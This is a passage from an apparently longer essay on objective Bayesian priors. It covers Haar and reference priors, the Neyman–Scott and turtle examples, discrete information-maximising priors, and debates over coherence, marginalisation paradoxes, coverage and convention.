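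Priors that respect a family of transformations in this way are called Haar priors, after Alfréd Haar. When shifts and changes of unit occur together, as in going from Celsius to Fahrenheit, there are two Haar priors. The left Haar prior, 1/σ², gives any set of means and spreads the same weight before and after the conversion. Jeffreys's general rule produces the same prior. One can produce every normal curve by stretching and shifting a standard curve, so a prior on stretches and shifts implies a prior on curves. Only the right Haar prior, 1/σ, implies the same prior on curves whichever curve serves as the standard.

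Statisticians generally prefer the right Haar prior because it makes posterior probabilities agree with coverage and, under some technical conditions, is the only invariant prior whose posteriors are limits of posteriors from proper priors. But symmetry alone does not determine the prior. Changing the units multiplies the density 1/σ, or any other power of σ, by a constant that cancels in Bayes' theorem. Many models also have too little symmetry for the method to work. The recovery rate has only one obvious symmetry, the exchange of recoveries and failures, and every Beta(a, a) prior satisfies it.

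### The prior from which data teach the most

In 1979 the statistician José Bernardo used information theory to address the problem. A prior that contains little information should leave much for the data to add, so he looked for the prior under which an experiment is expected to add the most information. Bernardo and Berger later developed the method together, and the resulting priors are called reference priors.

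The first step is to measure how much one data set teaches. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the posterior with the prior:

K(x) = ∫ p(θ | x) log[p(θ | x)/p(θ)] dθ.

It is zero if the data leave the prior unchanged, and it grows as the posterior moves away from the prior or becomes more concentrated. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits, where one bit is the information gained by learning the answer to a question with two equally probable answers.

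Nobody knows the data in advance, so the second step averages K(x) over all possible datasets, weighting each by its probability under the prior and the model together. This average is the expected gain, also called the mutual information between the parameter and the data. For a single patient, the expected gain is 0.44 bits under the Jeffreys prior, 0.28 under the uniform, 0.07 under the favourable and 0.03 under the sceptical. Someone with the sceptical prior expects a failure and would hardly change their mind after either result.

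The third step finds the prior with the largest expected gain as the experiment is repeated without limit. After n repetitions, the posterior is close to a normal distribution with variance 1/(n I(θ)), by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Putting its entropy into the expected gain gives approximately

½ log(n/2πe) + ∫ p(θ) log[√I(θ)/p(θ)] dθ.

The first term grows without bound but does not depend on the prior, so one can subtract it. The second is largest when p(θ) is proportional to √I(θ). For a smooth model with one parameter, the Jeffreys prior therefore maximises the gain. *Generalized mutual information and their reference priors under Csizar f-divergence* (2023) proves that the Jeffreys prior also maximises the gain under a wider class of divergences, not just Kullback and Leibler's.

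Bernardo's method also works where Jeffreys's formula does not. If the parameter can take only finitely many values, unlimited data will reveal the true one, and the expected gain is the entropy of the prior. The reference prior is then uniform, which is also the prior given by the principle of indifference and by maximum entropy. Bernardo's *Reference Analysis* (2005) also treats observations that are uniform between 0 and an unknown maximum θ, such as the waiting times of a passenger who arrives at random for a bus that comes every θ minutes. The posterior never approaches a normal curve in this model, so the usual link to Fisher information fails, but the method gives a prior proportional to 1/θ. If the longest of three waits is 12 minutes, the posterior median for θ is 15 minutes and there is a 5 per cent chance that θ exceeds 33.

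When the prior is too hard to derive mathematically, a computer can approximate it. For each of several values of θ, Bernardo's algorithm simulates many data sets, computes the log posterior density at that value for each data set, and averages the results. With 500 simulated samples of 25 observations at each of nine values, it closely reproduced a prior known from theory.

### Quantities that matter and quantities in the way

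Most models contain nuisance parameters, unknown quantities that the analyst has to allow for but does not want to learn about. Maximising the gain about all the parameters at once would bring back Jeffreys's general rule and its trouble with several means. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors*, recall the argument for proceeding in sequence instead. With a parameter of interest θ and a nuisance parameter λ, the steps are:

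1. Hold θ fixed and find the reference prior for λ.
2. Average the likelihood over λ with this prior, which leaves a model with θ alone.
3. Find the reference prior for θ in the reduced model, and multiply the two priors.

If the prior for λ is improper, the analyst carries out the steps on a series of ever larger bounded ranges and takes the limit.

Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published a problem in 1948 that shows what this corrects. Suppose a clinic weighs each of n patients twice to find out how accurate its scales are. Each patient has an unknown true weight μᵢ, and the errors have a common variance σ². The quantity of interest is σ², and the n weights are nuisance parameters. Let S² be the sum of the squared differences between each reading and the average of its pair. Each pair contributes σ² to this sum on average, so S²/n approaches σ² as n grows.

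Kass and Wasserman report that the general rule gives a prior proportional to 1/σ^(n+1) and a posterior mean for σ² of S²/(2n − 2). As n grows, this mean approaches half the true variance. If σ² is 1 kg² and 100 patients give the typical S² of 100, the posterior mean is 0.51 and the 95 per cent credible interval runs from 0.41 to 0.61. Weighing more patients narrows the interval but does not move it towards 1.

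When σ is the parameter of interest, Bernardo's steps give a constant prior for the weights. Averaging over the weights leaves a likelihood proportional to σ^(−n) exp(−S²/(2σ²)), and the reference prior for σ in this reduced model is 1/σ. The posterior mean of σ² becomes S²/(n − 2). For the same 100 patients, it is 1.02, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.35.

Jeffreys's separate treatment of means and spread gives the same prior, so reference priors are not the only solution to the problem. Kass and Wasserman also mention treating the patients' weights as draws from a common distribution, as in the hierarchical models for schools. The stepwise method has the advantage of reaching the good answer through a general procedure, whereas Jeffreys had to decide himself to treat the means and spread separately.

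### Dependence on the stopping rule

A prior derived from the model changes with the design of the experiment, even if the data are the same. Suppose the doctors had planned to stop at the third recovery, which came with the twelfth patient, instead of fixing the number of patients at twelve. The probability of this result would then be 55 θ³(1 − θ)⁹ instead of 220 θ³(1 − θ)⁹. The constant cancels in Bayes' theorem, so anyone with a fixed prior would reach the same posterior under either plan.

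The Fisher information, however, is different. Reaching three recoveries takes 3/θ patients on average, and each of them supplies information 1/(θ(1 − θ)). The total is 3/(θ²(1 − θ)), and the prior becomes

θ^(−1) (1 − θ)^(−1/2).

This prior has more weight at low rates, where the trial would run longer and provide more information. The posterior is Beta(3, 9.5) with a mean of 0.24, compared with Beta(3.5, 9.5) and a mean of 0.269 when the number of patients was fixed. Two doctors with the same twelve patients would report different recovery rates if they had planned to end the trial under different rules.

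A reference prior depends on the design of the experiment. This conflicts with the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence from an experiment lies in the likelihood of the data actually observed. Bernardo accepts the dependence but denies that it is a fault. A reference prior describes a state in which as much as possible remains to be learned from a particular experiment, so it can change with the design, whereas a person's real beliefs about a drug should not depend on when the trial stops. Scientists can agree to use the reference prior as a standard for comparison. Bernardo suggests reporting the results for several designs as a check on sensitivity.

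For the twelve patients, the two means differ by only 3 percentage points, about a quarter of the posterior standard deviation. The choice of prior becomes more awkward when evidence accumulates. Suppose a clinic runs one trial of each kind and sees 3 recoveries in 12 both times. Starting with the prior for the fixed-size trial and adding all the data gives a mean of 26.0 per cent, while starting with the other prior gives 24.5. Applying Jeffreys's rule to the combined experiment gives a mean between the two. Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2017), in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*, acknowledge that a second experiment may require a new prior, and that Bayes' theorem does not describe the resulting change in the posterior. The posterior from the first experiment then no longer serves as the prior for the second, as it would in the usual account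 of Bayesian learning.

### Dependence on the question

The reference prior also depends on which quantity is of interest, and this choice can have a very large effect. Bernardo discusses a question that came up in the Galápagos Islands in the 1980s. Zoologists caught 225 turtles on an isolated island, all with a feature that mainland turtles lack, and wanted to know the probability that every turtle on the island had it.

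Let N be the number of turtles on the island and R the number with the feature. If R is the quantity of interest, its reference prior is uniform over the values from 0 to N, and the posterior probability that R equals N is

(225 + 1)/(N + 1).

For an island with 10,000 turtles, this probability is 2.3 per cent. When the question is whether all the turtles have the feature, the reference prior gives probability 1/2 to "all" and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining values of R, the number of turtles with the feature. The posterior probability of "all" is then 99.6 per cent, and stays close to that for any large population.

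Most zoologists would find the second answer more sensible, and Bernardo recommends it for this question. Like the tests of an exact hypothesis described earlier, it depends on putting a lump of prior probability on one value. But both answers are probabilities of the same event given the same 225 turtles. A zoologist who wanted to estimate R and also to know whether it equals N would have to use two incompatible posteriors.

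In larger models, the analyst has to rank all the parameters by importance, either singly or in groups, and Kass and Wasserman note that different rankings generally lead to different priors. They also report that Bertrand Clarke and Wasserman showed that maximising the gain about the parameter of interest alone typically gives degenerate priors, which are useless for inference. The method therefore needs both the stepwise construction and the ranking.

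In his article arguing for objective analysis, Berger replies that objectivity is relative to a model and a goal. Once these are fixed, the formula leaves no room for personal preference. Bernardo uses "objective" in the same limited sense, to describe an analysis that depends only on the assumed model and the observed data, and accepts that choosing the model involves judgement. This answers the charge of inconsistency, because changing the goal changes the input to the formula. The answer is less helpful to someone who needs a single probability for a decision, like the zoologist with two questions.

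In *Overcoming Priors Anxiety* (1999), the physicist Giulio D'Agostini defended the priors of experienced scientists and discussed reference priors under the heading of Bayesian dogmatism. He thought the problem of choosing priors might become insoluble unless people accept that priors are subjective. An experienced physicist usually knows roughly how large an effect can be before measuring it, and a formula that uses only the model leaves this knowledge out. Bernardo's method can include some of it if the analyst considers only priors that satisfy agreed conditions and chooses the one with the largest gain. For the centre of a normal distribution, specifying the prior mean and variance leads to a normal prior. The method does not specify how a physicist should arrive at that mean and variance.

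### The best prior for a small experiment

Reference priors are derived by imagining unlimited repetitions of the experiment, even though analysts worry about priors mainly when data are scarce. For independent observations from the same model, the reference prior does not depend on the sample size. Bernardo insists that the limit is part of the definition, not an approximation. In his view, the prior should maximise the missing information, which is the gap between present and perfect knowledge that only unlimited data could close.

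Another, less principled reason for taking the limit is that the prior with the largest expected gain for a finite sample usually puts all its probability on a few isolated points, as Berger, Bernardo and Manuel Mendoza found in 1989. Kass and Wasserman give this as the reason for not maximising at a finite sample size.

Mattingly and colleagues describe the extreme case of a coin tossed only once. The prior that maximises the expected information gain assigns probability 1/2 to a coin that always lands heads and 1/2 to one that always lands tails. The toss then reveals which coin it is, so the gain is exactly one bit, compared with an expected 0.44 bits under the Jeffreys prior. For two tosses, the maximising prior assigns probability 15/34 to each of these coins and 2/17 to a fair one. The expected gain is 1.09 bits, compared with 0.70 under the Jeffreys prior.

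The points arise from a condition on the best prior. The divergence between the data that θ predicts and the data that the prior as a whole predicts must be the same at every value of θ to which the prior gives any probability, and no larger anywhere else. With finite data, this divergence is a very smooth function of θ, so unless it is constant, it can reach its maximum at only a finite number of points. An exact symmetry can make it constant, as with an unknown position on a circle, where the best prior is uniform.

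The best prior has more points when there are more data, and it has five for a measurement about as informative as ten tosses. *A scaling law from discrete to continuous solutions of channel capacity problems* (2017) studies how these points merge into the continuous Jeffreys prior in the limit of unlimited data. The number of points grows roughly as the 4/3 power of the parameter's range in standard errors, so the gaps between them shrink faster than the standard error does.

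Mattingly and colleagues propose using the discrete prior as it stands. They concede that it will almost certainly exclude the true value, but compare this to rounding a number to as many digits as the experiment can measure. The comparison is reasonable for a precise experiment but hard to accept for a trial of two patients. The discrete prior for two trials maximises the information expected from the data, but it is a poor prior for predicting the third patient's outcome. If both patients recovered, it would give a 94 per cent probability that the treatment cures everyone and a 97 per cent probability that the next patient recovers, whereas Laplace's rule gives 75 per cent for the next patient.

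The Jeffreys prior did well in the earlier simulation with samples of 20, so there is little reason to replace it with a discrete prior when the model has only one parameter. Relying on an imaginary limit of infinite data causes much bigger problems when the model has many parameters.

### Models with many parameters

Scientific models often have dozens of parameters, and the data usually determine only a few combinations of them. *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) collects examples from cell biology, particle accelerators, power grids and other fields. In most of them, the importance of the combinations, measured by the Fisher information, falls by a roughly constant factor from one combination to the next and spans many orders of magnitude. One cause is that predictions tend to vary smoothly. If a model predicts a smooth curve over time, a few measurements nearly fix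 the rest of the curve, which leaves little for the remaining combinations to affect.

Jeffreys's general rule measures volume in all directions at once, so it ignores the difference between important and unimportant parameter combinations. *Far from Asymptopia* (Abbott and Machta, 2022) illustrates the effect with a cone. Suppose the main parameter can lie anywhere between 0 and 50 standard errors. Another 25 parameters, which the experiment can hardly detect, can each change the predictions by at most one standard error, and this limit shrinks in proportion to the main parameter. The volume available to the 25 is then proportional to the 25th power of the main parameter, and so is the main parameter's prior under the general rule. That prior puts 94 per cent of its probability on the top tenth of the range. If the measured value is 10, the posterior mean is about 12, which is two standard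 errors too high.

A more realistic example in the same paper is a radioactive source containing several substances with unknown decay rates. Abbott and Machta took 26 readings of its total activity, with a fixed amount of noise, and varied the number of substances in the model. The Jeffreys prior gave a reasonable fit with three decay rates, but with 26 it was so concentrated that the posterior lay more than 20 standard deviations from the best fit to the data. The expected information gain fell below one bit, so the 26 readings would be expected to provide less information than the answer to one yes-or-no question. A conventional prior that gave each decay rate a log-normal distribution did better than the Jeffreys prior but also got worse as the number of rates grew.

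Fitting 26 rates to 26 noisy readings is an extreme case, and nobody would expect it to reveal the individual rates. But the predictions were wrong even though the data determined them well. Abbott and Machta found a milder version of this problem in models of enzyme reactions. They score a prior by how strongly it disfavours a model's predictions, measured at the parameter values where this effect is strongest. The Jeffreys prior scored about 14 bits with three reaction rates, where the resulting bias was not extreme, and 28 bits with eight.

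In principle, enough data would make every parameter measurable and justify the infinite-data limit. Abbott and Machta point out that some parameter combinations are commonly 10¹⁰ times less important than the leading one. Because precision improves only with the square root of the number of repetitions, compensating for this would take 10²⁰ repetitions of the experiment.

The discrete prior avoids this bias. In the decay example, its expected gain hardly changed once the model had more than three rates, because the points spread out only along the directions that the data can constrain. When data are scarce, most of the points lie on the edges of the parameter space, where the model becomes simpler. For a source with two decay rates, the rates are equal along one edge, so a single rate describes the source. Mattingly and colleagues estimate that measuring two rates instead of one in their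 example takes about 50 times as much data. The prior thus adjusts the model's complexity to the size of the experiment, which analysts usually do by hand.

Computing such a prior is hard. Abbott and Machta note that earlier numerical work had handled no more than two parameters, and they suggest approximating the best prior with a flexible family of distributions. *Variational inference for approximate objective priors using neural networks* (2025) similarly approximates reference priors by training a neural network to produce a prior with a high expected gain. An approximate prior could be continuous, which would remove the objection that it rules out nearly every value. It would still depend on the amount of data, so an analyst who later collected more would have to replace the prior rather than just update the posterior.

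The Jeffreys prior can work well even in models with many parameters. In logistic regression, which models the log-odds of an event as a sum of effects, statisticians use it as a penalty that keeps estimates from becoming too large. Their estimates are the parameter values that maximize the likelihood multiplied by the prior. David Firth showed in 1993 that, with a fixed number of parameters and n observations, the bias of these estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/n², compared with 1/n for maximum likelihood. In *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz (2023) ran a large computer experiment in which the number of parameters grew in proportion to the number of observations. After a simple rescaling, the estimates had little bias overall, even for data sets in which maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate. Their experiment concerns the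 peak of the posterior in one kind of model, while Abbott and Machta examine the whole posterior in models where most parameters barely affect the data. To judge whether the Jeffreys prior is safe, an analyst therefore has to consider how many parameters can be measured from the data, as well as how many the model has.

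## What would make a prior objective

Jeffreys's rule and the reference method derive a prior from a statistical model without using anyone's opinion, and their users often call the result objective. The word can mean at least four things. An objective prior might be the only one a rational person could hold given the same evidence, or one that obeys the rules of probability while adding no opinion to the data. It might also be one whose 95 per cent intervals contain the true value in about 95 per cent of uses, or the one statisticians have agreed on. A prior can meet one of these standards and fail another. Beta(800, 200) obeys the rules of probability, but if the true recovery rate is 25 per cent, its 95 per cent intervals after a trial of twelve will never contain it.

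Berger describes four positions that roughly match these meanings. The most ambitious is that statisticians should seek a single, completely coherent method for learning from data. Berger attributes this aim to Jeffreys and Jaynes and considers it unattainable. The second is that they should look for the best way to communicate uncertainty in one specific situation, such as estimating a correlation, without requiring coherence beyond it. Berger thinks statisticians can often do this. Where they can't, as in most tests and comparisons of models, Berger would settle for the third position, which is to adopt a convention. The least ambitious position is that objective Bayesian methods are ad hoc but useful techniques, which hardly any Bayesian with experience of data analysis would dispute.

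Jeffreys moved from believing in a uniquely correct probability towards accepting convention. In a 1931 book he wrote that on given data a proposition has "one and only one probability", and that anyone who assigns a different one is wrong. Kass and Wasserman found that this passage was missing from the 1957 edition. By 1955 Jeffreys accepted that there might be many equally good methods and that scientists could choose among them by international agreement, as they had with units of measurement. He still insisted on equal probabilities for a finite list of hypotheses when there was no reason to prefer any of them. When Savage remarked that nobody had managed to define "know nothing" precisely, Jeffreys questioned whether a definition was needed.

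### One prior that reason requires

Philosophers still argue about uniqueness, the position Jeffreys gave up. It holds that a body of evidence justifies only one degree of belief in any proposition, while permissivism holds that it sometimes justifies several. If uniqueness is true, and the people who held the four priors for the twelve patients had the same background knowledge, at least three of them started from an irrational prior.

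Roger White, the defender of the principle of indifference, argued for uniqueness in 2005. If the evidence in a trial permitted a juror to believe that the defendant is guilty and equally permitted the opposite belief, the juror could skip weighing the evidence and take a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random, since either would be rational. That seems absurd, because a belief picked at random is no guide to the truth, so White concludes that the evidence cannot permit both.

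Miriam Schoenfield replied for the permissivists in 2014 that people weigh evidence by different standards, such as how much importance they give to simplicity, and that each person regards their own standards as the most likely to lead to the truth. A juror who trusts her standards expects to do better by applying them than by taking the pill, even if she admits that another juror could rationally reach the opposite verdict. The weakness of this argument is that the juror's trust comes from the standards themselves. The theorems on merging opinions have the same limitation. Schoenfield's reply may show that a personal prior can be rational, but it gives nobody else a reason to adopt that prior.

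Proving uniqueness would not help an analyst much, because the proof would show that only one prior is rational without identifying it. The principle of indifference was the obvious candidate for identifying it, but its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. A permissivist can still reject some priors, such as Beta(800, 200), as unreasonable while accepting both the uniform and the Jeffreys prior. Sprenger (2017) takes a position of this kind in *The Objectivity of Subjective Bayesianism*, holding that evidence informs prior beliefs but usually leaves more than one of them rational.

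The philosopher Jon Williamson has developed the most detailed modern version of the view that a given body of evidence permits only one set of degrees of belief, or close to it. His objective Bayesianism requires that degrees of belief be probabilities, that they fit the evidence, including anything known about physical chances, and that they otherwise equivocate, or stay as close as the evidence allows to equal probabilities for the basic possibilities. If the evidence shows only that a patient's chance of recovery lies between 20 and 40 per cent, the degree of belief in recovery should be 40 per cent, the permitted value nearest to one half. Williamson defends equivocation as a form of caution, since extreme beliefs tend to lead to risky actions. He accepts that more than one set of beliefs may sometimes satisfy the norms.

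In this system, data affect beliefs through the norm that beliefs should fit the evidence. One way to apply this norm is to take a conventional 95 per cent confidence interval as the range of possible chances. For 3 recoveries in 12 patients, that interval runs from about 5 to 57 per cent, so the recommended degree of belief that the next patient will recover is one half. For 300 recoveries in 1,200, the recommended belief is about 27.5 per cent. The first answer is cautious, but it does not reflect that the twelve results are nearly five times as probable at a recovery rate of 25 per cent as at 50.

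### Obeying the rules of probability while adding no opinion

Every proper prior satisfies the rules of probability, even one that encodes a strong opinion. It is harder to find a prior that satisfies them and is also neutral, because many priors meant to add no opinion are improper. Their total probability is infinite, so the ordinary rules need not hold.

The statistician Mervyn Stone invented an example that Kass and Wasserman retell. Someone throws a four-sided die marked a, A, b and B many times and writes down the letters in order, but whenever a and A are next to each other they cancel, and so do b and B. The thrower keeps the resulting string, θ, hidden, then makes one more throw, applies the same rule and reveals the new string, x. The problem is to work out θ from x, and in particular whether the last throw cancelled a letter or added one.

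If x is aa, the hidden string was either a, followed by a throw of a, or it was aaa, aab or aaB, followed by the letter that cancelled its end. Each of these four strings had a probability of 1/4 of producing x. With a flat prior over all strings, each therefore has a posterior probability of 1/4, and in three of the four the last throw cancelled a letter. The same count works for any x, so given x, the probability of a cancellation is always 3/4. But given the hidden string, the probability is always 1/4, because only one face of the die cancels the string's last letter.

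The two answers cannot both be right, and betting shows which one to trust. Anyone who believed the posterior would consider it fair to stake 3 coins to win 1 on a cancellation. But whatever the hidden string was, they would lose three bets out of four and an average of 2 coins per bet.

Proper priors avoid the contradiction. Suppose the prior is uniform over all strings of up to p letters, where p is large. Each extra letter triples the number of possible strings, so most of the prior probability lies on strings at or near the maximum length. About two thirds of the time, x has p or p + 1 letters, and the analyst knows that the last throw must have added a letter. In the remaining third, the posterior probability of a cancellation is 3/4. The average over all cases is therefore 1/4, as it should be. Raising p leaves these proportions about the same. A flat prior over all strings has no maximum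 length, so it leaves out the cases where the analyst knows a letter was added. Stone proposed accepting an improper prior only if, with probability approaching 1, its posterior is close to the posterior from a proper prior.

Berger discusses a much milder case. One measurement x equals an unknown mean θ plus a normal error with standard deviation 1. A flat prior gives a probability of 1/2 that θ is below x, whatever x is. An opponent can exploit this at even odds by picking any number, such as 0, and betting that θ is below x when x is positive and above x when x is negative. The opponent wins with probability

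1/2 + Φ(−|θ|),

where Φ(−|θ|) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −|θ|. This is 66 per cent if θ is 1 and 50.1 per cent if θ is 3, and it always exceeds one half. Someone with a proper prior would not offer even odds every time. With a normal prior centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, for example, a measurement of 2 gives a probability of 92 per cent that θ is below it.

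Berger replies that almost any objective approach, Bayesian or frequentist, gives the answer 1/2 here, so freedom from such bets is too strict a condition when the aim is to communicate information. Sprenger similarly interprets Bayesian probabilities as judgements of plausibility within a model rather than as betting odds on the truth. Berger's reply is convincing for the normal mean, because the opponent gains much only by picking a number close to θ, which takes outside knowledge. It would not justify the flat prior in Stone's example, where the bettor loses 2 coins on average for every possible θ. Heath, Lane and Sudderth's definition of coherence separates the two cases, because it rules out an inference only if some finite set of bets guarantees an expected gain above a fixed positive amount for every true value. In the normal case, the opponent's gain shrinks towards zero as θ moves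 away from the chosen number.

Some standard default priors fail. Fienberg cites Morris Eaton and David Freedman, who constructed a Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees a loss) against the Jeffreys prior for the variances and correlations of several normal variables. In *Rejoinder*, Berger (2006) replies that statisticians had known this prior was bad for about thirty years and had since been finding better ones, while believable subjective priors for the same problem are extremely hard to construct. This is a reasonable defence of continuing the search, but it also means that someone has to judge which of the priors a formula produces to keep.

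### The marginalisation paradox

Improper priors can also make an answer depend on whether the analyst discards data that seem irrelevant, a problem Philip Dawid, Stone and James Zidek described in 1973. One of their examples, which Kass and Wasserman present in general form, involves a machine that breaks down at random. The gaps between breakdowns are 10, 4 and 1 days. The breakdown rate starts at an unknown value η and rises tenfold after either the first gap or the second, with equal prior probability.

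One analyst uses all the data and a flat prior for η. If the rate rises after gap k, let S_k be the sum of the gaps with the later ones multiplied by ten, so S₁ = 10 + 40 + 10 = 60 and S₂ = 10 + 4 + 10 = 24. Averaging the likelihood over η gives the two possibilities weights proportional to

100/S₁⁴ and 10/S₂⁴,

and the probability that the rate rose after the first gap is 20 per cent. This answer depends only on the ratios 10 : 4 : 1, since measuring the gaps in hours would not affect it. A second analyst who knows only the ratios should therefore be able to reach it too. The distribution of the ratios does not involve η, so this analyst needs no prior for it. But the correct weights for the ratios are

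100/S₁³ and 10/S₂³,

which give 39 per cent.

The second analyst could match the first by starting with odds of 0.4 to 1 on an early rise instead of even odds. Different gaps would require different starting odds, so no single prior for the time of the rise reproduces the first analyst's answers. The paradox cannot occur with a proper prior. If the answer from all the data depends only on the ratios, averaging it over the rest of the data leaves it unchanged, and the average must equal the answer from the ratios alone. This averaging can fail when the prior's total probability is infinite. Here, replacing the flat prior with the unit-free density 1/η removes the conflict, and both analysts get 39 per cent.

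Berger's own example is the correlation between two normal variables. One right Haar prior gives a posterior for the correlation that has exactly the right coverage and matches the distribution Fisher derived without a prior, yet it produces a marginalisation paradox. Berger finds it surprising, at the very least, that an analysis can be correct by such different standards and still count as incoherent. The reference prior for the correlation avoids the paradox, so not every default prior has this problem, but exact coverage evidently does not prevent it.

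Berger argues that the charge of incoherence applies to subjective analysis too. An expert can state only a few features of a prior, and never with perfect accuracy, so the analyst must fill in the rest. If the analyst fits a convenient family of curves that depends on the experiment, two experiments on the same quantity will produce two priors for it. Asking the expert about the parameter will also almost certainly produce a different prior from asking about future data. In the correlation problem, three hours of questions about all five parameters would lead to a different answer from three hours about the correlation alone. Berger calls such conflicts practical marginalisation paradoxes.

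This is a fair description of practice, but the two kinds of failure differ. If an expert's prior is written as a proper distribution, all the conclusions drawn from it are consistent, even if the prior represents the expert badly. In Stone's example, the prior itself causes the contradiction, so applying it more carefully would not help. Berger's comparison does show that subjective analysts cannot claim the theory's full coherence merely by naming a prior. Senn (2008), in *Comment on article by Gelman*, agrees that using priors and Bayes' theorem is not the same as being coherent in Savage's sense.

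Coherence alone would not make a prior objective. Draper (2006) points out in *Coherence and calibration* that a perfectly coherent analyst can insert strong prior information that later turns out to be badly wrong. Draper therefore also asks how often an analyst's predictions come true.

### Good performance in repeated use

Berger's main evidence on this question comes from a medical problem. In 1999 the psychiatrist Douglas Mossman wanted an interval for the probability that a patient with a positive test result has the disease. Let p₀ be the share of people with the disease, p₁ the share of ill people who test positive and p₂ the share of healthy people who do. By Bayes' theorem the probability is

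θ = p₀p₁/(p₀p₁ + (1 − p₀)p₂).

All three rates are unknown, and a separate sample provides data on each. Berger suggested this procedure:

1. For each rate, use the Jeffreys prior and draw a random value from the posterior, which is Beta(s + 1/2, n − s + 1/2) after s positive cases among n.
2. Put the three values into the formula for θ.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, sort the results and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent.

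Mossman set up the procedure in a spreadsheet within a few hours. To check whether its intervals had the coverage a frequentist would want, Mossman and Berger simulated data with three samples of 20 and compared the procedure with three classical methods. The table gives the percentage of data sets in which the 95 per cent interval missed the true θ on the left and on the right. The ideal is 2.5 per cent on each side.

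| True p₀, p₁, p₂ | Jeffreys priors | Log odds | Gart–Nam | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 75%, 25% | 2.86, 2.71 | 1.53, 1.55 | 2.77, 2.57 | 2.68, 2.45 |
| 10%, 90%, 10% | 2.23, 2.47 | 0.17, 0.03 | 1.58, 2.14 | 0.83, 0.41 |
| 50%, 90%, 10% | 2.81, 2.40 | 0.04, 4.40 | 2.40, 2.12 | 1.25, 1.91 |

Berger concludes that the Jeffreys intervals perform better than any of the classical ones. Only the Jeffreys intervals stay near 2.5 on both sides in all three rows, and Berger reports that they are also shorter on average. In the first row, however, the Gart–Nam and delta methods are slightly closer to the ideal.

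B. L. Welch and H. W. Peers showed in 1963 that, in smooth models with one parameter, the coverage error of a one-sided interval generally shrinks like 1/√n, but like 1/n under the Jeffreys prior. Kass (2006), in *Kinds of Bayesians*, considers coverage a good way to choose among default rules. Wasserman (2006), in *Frequentist Bayes is Objective*, goes further and argues that Bayesian procedures with good frequentist properties are objective.

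A problem with this definition is that many priors can pass the test. Draper expects that other beta priors with parameters near one half would have done about as well as the Jeffreys prior in Mossman's problem, and Berger concedes that uniform priors probably would too. In the trial of twelve, if the true recovery rate is 25 per cent, the 95 per cent interval contains it in 95.4 per cent of trials under the Jeffreys prior and 91.4 per cent under the uniform. If the true rate is 20 per cent, the figures are 91.2 and 98.1 per cent. Because there are so few possible results, coverage jumps as the true rate changes, and neither prior is better at every rate.

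Coverage also depends on the true rate. Under the favourable prior, the interval contains a true rate of 25 per cent in only 16 per cent of trials, but it contains a true rate of 80 per cent in more than 99 per cent. If the recovery rates of many treatments followed the favourable prior, the interval's average coverage would be exactly 95 per cent. Good coverage at every possible rate therefore matters more to someone who does not know which treatments will be tested than to an expert with good reasons to expect high rates.

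*Subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics* (Goldstein, 2006) makes the same point about drug regulation. Suppose a careful analysis finds a drug dangerous because similar drugs have had bad effects, while a procedure with good coverage leaves out that evidence and passes the drug. Goldstein doubts that a regulator would accept the likely mistake of licensing it because other decisions will balance it out. Before seeing the data, everyone can agree that a 95 per cent interval has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value. Seeing the actual interval may change that, most obviously if it is empty. Goldstein still regards good coverage as much better than nothing when an analyst lacks the time or skill for a full subjective analysis.

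Draper describes a case in which an informative prior gave a better prediction. In 1992 a Scottish trial of 311 patients reported that the clot-dissolving drug anistreplase cut deaths after heart attacks by 49 per cent. Stuart Pocock and David Spiegelhalter thought this effect was implausibly large, since similar drugs had shown much smaller ones. They combined the trial with a prior based on those drugs and predicted a reduction of about 27 per cent. A review of the evidence in 2000 put it at about 17 per cent. A default prior would have given an estimate close to 49 per cent, though one example cannot show that informative priors usually predict better.

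Berger rejects coverage as the definition of objectivity for another reason. In some problems, any procedure that guarantees 95 per cent coverage must sometimes report the whole number line as its 95 per cent interval, which is silly because the whole line certainly contains the true value. *Frasian Inference* (Wasserman, 2011) discusses cases where posterior probabilities and confidence levels disagree extremely, so an analyst cannot always have both. Fienberg adds that good forecasts need more than calibration. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people tell which days will be wet.

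The result of a coverage simulation is objective in that anyone can check it, whatever their opinions about the disease. The result shows only that the Jeffreys prior is useful for Mossman's problem when there is no outside information to include.

### An agreed convention

If several priors perform about equally well, statisticians could agree on one. Kass and Wasserman imagine a catalogue of standard priors for common models, which analysts would use by default. Nobody would have to claim that these priors represent ignorance. Sprenger (2012), in *The Renegade Subjectivist*, suggests a similar role for Bernardo's reference priors, as a common standard against which people can measure the effect of their own opinions. A convention fixed in advance would also stop analysts from trying several priors and reporting the one that gives the answer they want.

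There are too many candidates for an objective prior. For the twelve patients, Jeffreys's rule gives two different priors, depending on when the doctors planned to stop, and Laplace's uniform prior is a third. A rule by Melvin Novick and W. J. Hall, which calls for an improper prior that becomes proper after a minimal sample, leads to the Haldane prior. Arnold Zellner's rule gives a prior proportional to θ^θ (1 − θ)^(1−θ), which leads to a posterior mean of about 27.4 per cent. The five posterior means range from 24.0 to 28.6 per cent. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the data, so agreeing on any of these priors would do little harm here. The rules can disagree much more after a run with no recoveries, or in a model with many parameters.

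Kadane (2006), in *Is “Objective Bayesian Analysis” objective, Bayesian, or wise?*, objects that the rules contradict each other and that no higher principle determines which to apply. Berger admits that the number of competing priors can bewilder casual users, but finds that comparing reference priors, symmetry arguments and coverage usually shows one prior to be best. He was preparing a list of unique recommendations with Bernardo and Dongchu Sun. Kadane likens this to the end of Fisher's attempt to do without priors, when the only official examples were those Fisher personally endorsed. Gelman, commenting on Berger's article, agreed with much of it but thought it unnecessarily privileged certain improper priors. He preferred vague proper priors combined with checks of the model. So even people who want defaults disagree about which ones to adopt.

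Jeffreys's comparison with units of measurement is also imperfect. A length in yards converts exactly into metres, so the choice of unit cannot make a measurement wrong. But converting a posterior based on one prior into a posterior based on another requires redoing the analysis, and a conventional prior can lead to bad predictions.

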